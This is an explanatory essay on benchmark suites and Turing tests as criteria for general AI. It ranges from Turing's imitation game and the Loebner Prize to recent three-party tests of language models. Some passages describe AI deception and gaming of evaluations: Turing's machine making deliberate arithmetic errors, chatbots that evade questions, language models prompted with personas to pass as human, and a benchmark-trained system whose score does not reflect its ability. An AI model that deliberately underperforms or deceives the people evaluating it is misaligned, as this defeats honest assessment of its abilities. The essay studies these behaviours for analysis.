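# Benchmark suites and the Turing test as ways to decide when general AI has arrived

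## Two ways to turn "general AI" into something testable

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Unlike a chess program, it could do most of the mental work that people do and learn more of it as needed. The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. The term has since spread from technical papers to company charters, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its GPT-6 Astra model.

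Nobody can check whether general AI has arrived without first deciding what would count as general AI. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) differ widely. One requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI has achieved AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a condition that a machine as intelligent as the average person might not meet.

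### Why a vague word needs a rule

An operationalisation is a rule that replaces a vague idea with something people can observe and score. Doctors operationalise health, for example, when they record a patient's body mass index. The physicist Percy Bridgman coined the phrase "operational definition" in 1927, and psychologists eagerly adopted it because much of what they study has no obvious unit of measurement.

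Forecasters need such rules because a forecast is useless if nobody can tell afterwards whether it came true. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, include Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitely whether the event happened. The site gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. "When will general AI arrive?" has the same problem, because the clairvoyant could see everything the machines of 2040 do and still not know whether general AI had arrived.

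Bets run into the same trouble. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that as the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to clarify the question. A bet on general AI would have to define "intelligence", which is much harder than defining "restaurant".

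Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when anyone can announce its arrival, and that this timing can affect company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A criterion from a firm that profits from one verdict may still be sound, but it is not independent. Even a seemingly simple definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, so two people who fill in these details differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

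A written rule will not end every dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement between AGI forecasts to differing definitions, but adds that people who share both a definition and the same information still disagree. The main benefit of a written rule is that people can argue about whether it is a good one before they know what result it will give.

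### A list of exams and a conversation

Most proposed rules for deciding whether an AI is general belong to one of two families. In an example of the first, a committee picks ten exams that test skills such as arithmetic, reading, history, interpreting drawings, and recalling a story from the day before. It gives them to several hundred ordinary adults, who average 80 marks out of 100. The committee then declares that any machine averaging 80 or more is general AI.

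*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) seriously proposes something close to this. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" is similar, but it requires a system to pass four set tests instead of averaging its scores.

Tests in this family use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the answers. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Researchers can combine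 several benchmarks into a composite score, as with the ten exams.

The second family consists of Turing tests, named after Alan Turing, who proposed the idea in 1950. In one version, a judge chats by keyboard for half an hour with two hidden partners, one a person and one a machine, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over many rounds.

A committee chooses a benchmark suite's tasks in advance, so anyone can repeat the tests and see exactly where a machine lost marks, but the suite doesn't measure anything the committee forgot to include. In a Turing test, the judge can raise any subject that can be discussed in text, including one that no developer foresaw. However, the result depends on who the judge is, and it measures how closely a machine resembles a person rather than how capable it is.

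### Measuring progress and marking arrival

People use both kinds of test to measure progress toward general AI and to decide whether it has arrived. Measuring progress requires a scale that shows how much better this year's system is than last year's. Deciding whether general AI has arrived requires a threshold. A scale can be excellent without including one, just as a thermometer has no mark for "a hot day" until somebody chooses a temperature. A pass-or-fail test may identify arrival well enough without showing how close the failing systems came to passing.

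The difference shows in what happens when a benchmark wears out. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both that the top scores be statistically alike and that they lie near the benchmark's ceiling. (Systems that all cluster at 30 out of 100 have merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull the scores apart again.) To put a number on the clustering, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and compute

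S = exp(−R²).

A gap equal to the standard error gives an S of about 0.37, and a gap twice that size gives about 0.02. The closer S is to 1, the less useful the benchmark is for telling which top system is better.

A saturated benchmark is no longer useful as a scale, but it may still serve as a threshold because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, saturation of a valid benchmark means that the task counts as solved. Saturation is not the same as reaching human level, since every leading system might beat people on a test while the systems' scores still differ widely from one another.

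Some writers would give up thresholds altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that abilities do not emerge together, so there is "no clear finish line", and that policy should track particular dangerous skills such as advanced cyberattack. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also prefer a path with several levels to a single endpoint. They have a point, because the exact cut-off can affect the date more than the underlying ability does. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, gives the example of asking when machines could do 100% of jobs instead of 99.999%. A few odd occupations that nobody cares about, such as underwater basket weaving, might shift the date. But a bet or a contract has to settle at some moment, and a policy that tracks dangerous skills needs cut-offs for those skills too.

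### An educated adult or every expert

The threshold for general AI depends on the level of ability the speaker has in mind, which is separate from breadth. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues base their levels on the same distinction between generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. Their "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while superintelligence outperforms everyone. They think OpenAI's charter definition best fits the 99th-percentile level, well above what many other writers mean by AGI.

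Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, not the superhuman sum of what all such adults know. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise use "AGI" for the level of a median person. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, so a brilliant result in one field doesn't show whether a system has the breadth of an ordinary adult.

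The ordinary adult needs defining too. Test designers decide what counts as human level using a human baseline, which is how people score on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English essays only with those of adults literate and fluent in English. The two groups' median scores will differ, and a machine could score between them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human level" as a definition because people vary too much in education, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed reference point. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical theory of general intelligence, but it matters less to two people making a bet, who only have to agree on a sample beforehand.

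### Whether the test measures the ability

Even if the committee settles all this, its exams might still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which traces the idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, explains that a "construct" is a quality, such as reasoning, that cannot be measured directly the way height can. Validity has several aspects, and consistency does not guarantee it. A bathroom scale stuck at 60 kilograms is consistent but does not measure weight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give steady scores while leaving out much of the ability in question.

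A test may cover only part of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) contrasts the full scope of a construct with the part of it that is easy to measure. Lists of exams tend to favour facts because facts are easier to test than the capacity to learn a job. A test can also miss part of a single subject. Bean and colleagues mention mathematics exams for pupils without calculators, in which the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. A machine's marks on those exams would not show how well it handles harder numbers. A conversation can in principle cover any topic, but it covers only what the judge thinks to ask.

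A valid test should also agree with other measures of the same ability. If three mathematics benchmarks rank the same systems in three quite different orders, at least one of them is measuring something other than mathematics. A mathematics test is also suspect if its scores track spelling scores as closely as they track scores on other mathematics tests. This second check is hard to apply to tests of general ability, because general ability should affect nearly every score. A more basic problem, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), is that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a new one can only be checked against an older one that may itself be invalid.

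Perhaps the most important question for general AI is whether a score predicts performance elsewhere, since the ten exams don't matter for their own sake. Exams work tolerably well on people because human abilities tend to be correlated. A woman who passes a medical licensing exam can almost certainly remember what a patient told her that morning. An examiner can't assume this of a machine. Burnell and colleagues therefore insist that tests of mental ability cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where people intend to use it.

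Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target. The crudest way this happens to a benchmark is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a system's training data. Bean and colleagues warn that it can occur even when developers act in good faith. Burnell and colleagues recommend the usual remedy, which is to keep the questions secret. But even if no question leaks, developers keep the techniques that raise their scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so over the years their methods come to fit that benchmark in particular. A test that was valid when it was written may therefore no longer be valid when a machine passes it.

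### False passes and false failures

Suppose two machines take the committee's ten exams, which have a pass mark of 80. One of them, Crammer, has trained on every past paper. It scores 90 on nine exams and zero on the tenth, which requires the candidate to learn a new card game from a page of rules. Its average is 81, so the committee declares it general AI. This is a false pass, because Crammer cannot learn a game that a child could learn in an afternoon.

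Apprentice can learn the card game, and within a week it can learn any desk job about as well as an ordinary adult. It gives correct answers worth 85 marks on each paper, but a simple program marks the papers and rejects "twelve kilometres" where the answer key has "12 km". Apprentice loses ten marks per exam this way, averages 75 and fails, even though it is the general system and the narrow one passed.

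The committee could add a rule that a candidate must score at least 60 on every exam. This would stop Crammer, but one badly designed exam could then make a general system fail despite a high average. The stricter rule therefore produces fewer false passes and more false failures. Which error is worse depends on what the test is for. Someone preparing safety measures may prefer an early alarm to a missed arrival, while someone who owes money on the day AGI arrives will care more about avoiding a false pass.

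Forecasters call a false pass a "spurious resolution", an event that fits the wording of a question but not its intention. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about loss of life in an incident in the South China Sea, which could be settled by a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat. A threshold can also go unmet for years because nobody has tried to meet it, which is something like a false failure. In the guide's example, a forecast of when a program would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human depended largely on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try.

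The conversational test can also give the wrong result for the same two machines. Crammer, trained on millions of chat logs, gets through ten minutes of small talk without a mistake. The judge identifies Apprentice as soon as it instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers or truthfully answers that it is a machine. If the judge had explained the card game to both and asked for a move, Crammer would have been the one to struggle.

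## Turing's imitation game and the Loebner Prize

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether machines can think, but he thought the question was too vague to answer. He pointed out that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which would be absurd. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) therefore replaced the question with a conversational test, adapted from a guessing game about men and women, whose result anyone could observe. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, describes Turing's proposal as "a simple operational definition of intelligence", although people still disagree about whether Turing meant it as a definition.

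### The rules of 1950

In the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They communicate by typing, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he has a man play the woman's part, without remarking on the change. In most later tests, the interrogator simply has to decide which of two hidden witnesses is human.

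The interrogator can ask about anything that fits into text. Turing's examples are a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, solves the chess problem, and after about 30 seconds gives the sum as 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says elsewhere in the paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Witnesses may boast about their strength or beauty, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones.

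### The 70% forecast and the 50% standard

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would then pass for the human in at least 30% of games, a figure Turing gave as a forecast and did not call a pass mark.

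Recent experimenters use a stricter standard than a 30% win rate. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, count a machine as passing when interrogators who compare it directly with a person do no better than chance, so the machine wins about 50% of the time. When a machine wins only 30% of the time, interrogators can still tell it from the person, though imperfectly, because they are right more than twice as often as they are wrong.

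Turing's original question implies another standard, that the machine should fool the interrogator as often as the man does. If men succeeded in 40% of games, a machine would have to succeed in 40% to match them. A tester would first have to run the game with men and women to find that figure.

Turing also left open several practical details that anyone betting on a Turing test has to settle first. He didn't say what makes an interrogator "average" or how many interrogators a test needs. The five minutes appear only in his forecast, and he didn't say whether they cover one witness or both. He offered the human witness no reward for being convincing, although a bored witness who types one-word answers makes the machine's job much easier. In 1952 he said the machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of a jury who "should not be expert about machines". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI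 Succeeded?*, quotes this remark and concludes that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only a variety of tests that resemble it.

### Why behaviour might be enough

Turing's main defence of the game is a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing answered that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same is true of people. Rather than argue endlessly over whether other people think, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing saw no reason to reject conversation as evidence of thought in machines when we accept it in people.

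Turing thought Jefferson would change his mind if he could question the sonnet-writing machine. In Turing's imagined oral exam, the examiner asks the machine why it compared someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day, and it replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Examiners use the same method to find out whether a student understands a subject or has memorised it.

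A critic can reply that, besides seeing how other people behave, we know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, which makes it safer to infer that they have minds. This is a good reply if the question is whether a machine has thoughts or feelings. It is weaker against claims about what the machine can do, because a witness that can defend every line of a poem has shown an ability, however it does so.

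How much a pass proves depends on how one interprets the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes a behaviourist reading, in which thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, and an inductive reading, in which passing is only evidence about the machine's inner workings. In a third reading, a machine thinks if people respond to it as a thinker in the game. Deciding whether general AI has arrived requires only something like the inductive reading, with a pass treated as evidence of a broad set of abilities.

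### Judges who are easy to fool

The philosopher Keith Gunderson attacked the test in 1964 by describing a different game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator guesses whether it was a man or a woman. A device that drops a box of rocks on the foot might produce just as many wrong guesses, but nobody would credit the rocks with any human ability. Gunderson concluded that success in an imitation game shows little about how the imitator works, and that one kind of performance is not enough to establish thought. The best reply is that stepping on a toe is a single act, while a conversation can cover poetry, chess, arithmetic and whatever else the interrogator thinks of, though this holds only if the interrogator does ask about a wide range of subjects.

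Interrogators may not bother, because people readily see minds where there are none. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and repeating the user's sentences with the pronouns swapped. Some users treated it as a real therapist, and the tendency to respond to a simple program as if it had a mind became known as the ELIZA effect. Rapaport describes a session in which a user pretended to be Hamlet. ELIZA happened to repeat an early remark at a point where it seemed to fit, and the user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the insight was entirely the user's own.

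This objection matters for judging ability, since a machine that wins through the judge's generosity has shown very little. Having interrogators compare the machine with a real person helps but isn't sufficient, because interrogators who couldn't tell any machine from a person would give every machine a win rate of 50%. A tester therefore has to show that the same interrogators can catch a weak machine. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for this purpose, and their interrogators picked it as the human in 23% of games, well below chance. But 23% for a program from the 1960s is close to the 30% in Turing's forecast, which is a good reason not to use 30% as a pass mark.

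### Human quirks

Robert French objected in 1990 that an intelligent machine could fail the test because it hadn't lived a human life. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, and who decide that a thing flies only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, a test that helicopters and bats fail. In Turing's test, an interrogator can ask questions whose answers depend on human experience, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People's answers draw on thousands of half-conscious associations. The interrogator can survey some people beforehand, learn the usual ratings, and catch any machine without that background, however intelligent it is. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls this a strong argument that the test is too difficult to be interesting.

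Turing anticipated a version of French's argument. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Likewise, a machine might think in its own way and fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but said that it need not trouble us if a machine does pass. That seems right, because French's argument doesn't make a pass less impressive, even though it makes failure uninformative about intelligence.

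The objection is also somewhat weaker in practice than it was. French assumed that a machine would need something like human experience to pick up human associations, but modern language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their experiences. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the models. Excess ability can still give a machine away, as it did Apprentice, so the test can penalise the breadth that a test of general AI should reward.

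### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test with no intelligence. A conversation of limited length can start in only finitely many ways, and each opening has finitely many sensible replies. Every possible conversation can therefore be stored in a branching tree, with each move as a node (Grant, 2022). The machine finds the interrogator's words on the tree and prints the reply stored there. Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers call the machine Blockhead, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present it as a knockdown objection to the test.

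No one could build it. Suppose an interrogator types 1,000 characters during the test, and that on average only two choices for each next character make sense. The table then needs

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turing's forecast assumed a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹. Even if every digit of that storage somehow held a complete reply, the table would run out after about 30 characters. A real machine that passes a long, varied test must be producing its replies in some more economical way.

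Block's philosophical point still holds, because he needed only a possible machine to show that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence. For a test of ability, the greater worry is a machine like Crammer, a partial Blockhead whose prepared answers cover only small talk. An interrogator can expose such a machine by asking questions that nobody could have prepared for.

### Symbols without understanding

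John Searle objected in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of the language. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing that he doesn't do in the room.

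The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand. Defenders of the reply object that his failure to understand may not show that the process he carries out lacks understanding. Rapaport argues instead that we don't decide whether people are intelligent by looking at how their neurons fire. If someone asked Rapaport what he was doing, he could truthfully say "firing neurons", but he was also writing an essay.

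Whoever is right, the room still gives good answers, and a company could use it to reply to letters in Chinese. Searle's argument therefore doesn't affect definitions of general AI that refer only to what a system can do, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer thought or consciousness from a system passing the test.

### Credulous and incredulous judges of language models

Rapaport applies these positions to language models by distinguishing two kinds of judge. A credulous judge is an ordinary person having a friendly conversation, who either can't tell the model from a person or isn't trying to. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks language models have passed with credulous judges but have not won general acceptance from incredulous ones.

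Many people now unknowingly act as credulous judges, for example when they trust the AI-written summary above their search results as they would trust an answer from a knowledgeable person. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, the summary merged two men with that name and described an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science and technology policy.

Rapaport lists eighteen things that an incredulous judge might look for, including initiative, learning from experience and a concern for truth. He admits that models improve almost daily and may already do some of what he says they can't. Planning is a clear example, since AI agents now plan and carry out long programming jobs. A more lasting difficulty is that such a judge checks for a list of required abilities instead of asking whether the machine can be told from a person. This is close to running a benchmark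 suite by conversation. Rapaport also has the judge compare the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human who has most or all of the listed features, a standard that many ordinary adults might not meet.

Language models also complicate Turing's oral exam. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. This is a good reason, but it may have nothing to do with how the model chose the words. Rapaport points out that people have the same problem, since some patients with surgically divided brains confidently invent explanations for their own behaviour. The exam can show that a witness has the real ability to give good reasons, but not that those reasons produced the original answer.

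### The first Loebner contest

For four decades, people debated Turing's test far more often than they ran it. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, explains in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he once hoped to write a conversational program but realised that, even if it could pass the test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He set up an annual contest and insisted that somebody win a prize every year, however primitive the entries.

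The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The organisers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to a single topic chosen by the witness and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement and chosen for having no expertise in computer science, talked to six programs and two people. The organisers had planned on four people and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but computer trouble and press deadlines cut these to two and about seven. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

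On average, the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judged Joseph Weintraub's program to be human. The program owed much of this success to its topic, "whimsical conversation", which let nonsensical answers pass as whimsy. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about the subject.

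Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who refereed the contest, gave the name "PARRY's finesse" to Weintraub's strategy of choosing a character whose expected failings would excuse the program's own. PARRY was a program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of its conversations alongside those of real patients could not tell them apart better than chance. Critics argued that this was because people expect such a patient to give evasive and irrelevant answers.

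The ban on trickery protected such programs. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both. Jones and Bergen later found that interrogators who said something strange, such as nonsense words, were among the most accurate, so the organisers may have banned one of the best ways to identify a program.

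The programs also benefited because the organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human. Only two human witnesses were left, so any judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to count a program as human to reach two.

### Bronze, silver and gold

Loebner's prizes eventually had three levels. The International Herald Tribune (2001) and the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) give the terms.

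| Award | Requirement | Prize | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Most human-like program that year | $2,000 in 2001, $4,000 in 2011 | One every year |
| Silver | Fool half the judges in text | $25,000 | None |
| Gold | Pass with speech and vision as well as text | $100,000 | None |

The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995, but evasion still worked well in short conversations. Suppose people dodge a fifth of the questions they get, and a scripted program dodges two fifths. Each dodge then doubles the odds that the witness is the program. If the judge considers nothing else, three dodges raise even odds to only eight to one, and a friendly judge may put the dodges down to shyness. Ten dodges would raise the odds to about a thousand to one, but a judge with five minutes and two witnesses may never see that many. A wrong answer can expose a program at once, so its author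 does better to make it change the subject than attempt an answer. Jason Hutchens, who wrote the winning program of 1996, later published an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

The scoring could have the same effect. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the answers to the twenty questions that the organisers used to choose that year's finalists, each worth up to two points. A program called Tutor came first with 27 points. It received full marks for saying that it wasn't sure who said "I have a dream", that it had no good film to recommend, and that asking about someone's age is impolite. A person might plausibly say any of these things, which is what the contest rewarded, but they are almost no evidence of what Tutor could do. A lecturer at the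 University of Rochester proposed disqualifying any witness that persists in joking or pursuing its own topics. This rule would have excluded Weintraub's program, but also some real people.

Longer questioning made evasion harder. In 2008, when judges had five minutes to question both a program and a person, a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges. By 2011 judges had 25 minutes, and none of the four finalists fooled anyone. Four schoolboys who served as junior judges that year had only ten minutes with each program, and they also identified the machine every time. The comparison is rough because the programs and judges changed from year to year, but it is consistent with programs relying on a limited stock of tricks.

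No program came close to winning the silver award in the later contests. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, four judges in the 2018 contest each spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, and a program had to fool at least two judges to win silver. Mitsuku, a chatbot by Steve Worswick, took bronze that year. Worswick complained that being human-like isn't the same as being intelligent. For example, a program that correctly gives the population of Norway looks less human than one that says "no idea".

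Four judges are also too few for a reliable verdict. A perfect imitator, which each judge would pick as the human half the time, would fool two or more of the four with probability

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16,

or about 69%, so it would miss the silver medal almost a third of the time. A much weaker program with a 20% chance against each judge would win silver about 18% of the time. The rule has nevertheless had a second life, because an equivalent of the silver award is one of the four conditions in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI.

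The gold medal also required speech and vision, which put it further out of reach of programs that couldn't hold a typed conversation. The contest attracted few serious researchers, as Shieber had predicted. He compared it to an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Everyone would have attached springs to their shoes because there was no time to invent the wing, and the next year they would have built bigger springs. In 1992 the number of entries fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy.

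Loebner replied that a guaranteed annual prize gave people time to pursue long-term goals, and that research on springs might prove useful. Later events supported Shieber, since the language models that reached 50% in three-party tests came from research on predicting text rather than from the contest, which had ended by then. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports a fifth win for Mitsuku at the final event. The organisers had abandoned the Turing format, and members of the public chatted with seventeen programs that they knew were machines.

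### Eugene Goostman

The best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from a different competition. On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London that it was human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed because it had exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast.

This was a false pass because it relied on treating Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark. After five-minute conversations, two thirds of the judges still gave the right answer. Like PARRY, Eugene also had a persona that excused its failings. It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to overlook its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. Three years earlier, Eugene had come eighth out of nine when an audience at Exeter voted on which programs gave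 the most human-like answers to twenty set questions.

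## Three-party Turing tests of language models

Large language models can hold a typed conversation on almost any subject, which Eugene Goostman and the Loebner programs could not. Researchers first tried them in two-party tests, in which an interrogator talks to one hidden witness and says whether it is a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, but they judged real people to be human more often than they did either program.

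A figure of 54% from a two-party test is hard to interpret. The interrogator can compare the witness only with their own idea of how people type, and a trusting interrogator may call nearly everyone human. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and knows that there is one of each, so they cannot call both human.

### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 three-party games played by two groups: 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and wrote the first message in each. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length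 so that typing speed would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA. The three language models each received a prompt, written instructions to follow throughout a conversation. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama after a pilot study with five prompts and seven models.

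| Machine witness | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When interrogators compared GPT-4.5 in its persona with a real person, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human almost three-quarters of the time. They chose Llama in the same persona about half the time, and both models did much worse with the plain prompt. Interrogators chose ELIZA far less than half the time, so they weren't all guessing.

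Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to satisfy with fewer games, so a tester who wants a machine to pass can improve its chances by running fewer. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, or 42%. Pure guessing would produce a result at least that low about one time in eleven, which isn't rare enough to be significant, so under this rule GPT-4.5 passed with that group even without a persona. With the same 42% over 760 games, it would have been more than four standard deviations below chance and would have failed.

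This problem affects Llama's result but not GPT-4.5's with the persona, which is far above 50% in both groups. Llama won 49 of 108 games against the students, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitator, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and a 15-minute limit. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Over 396 games, GPT-5 in the persona had a win rate of 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

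GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games. If the interrogators had guessed, it would have won 75 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(150 × ½ × ½) ≈ 6.1 games.

It won 14 more than that, which is about 2.3 standard deviations (14/6.1). Guessing would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Jones and Bergen put the figure at 5% and call the result marginal. The experiment is good evidence that these interrogators couldn't identify the human more often than chance, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 seemed more human than the people did.

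The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Llama used the same persona against Prolific workers in both experiments, and its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance. A conversation lasting hours could reveal much more than one lasting 15 minutes.

### What the interrogators asked

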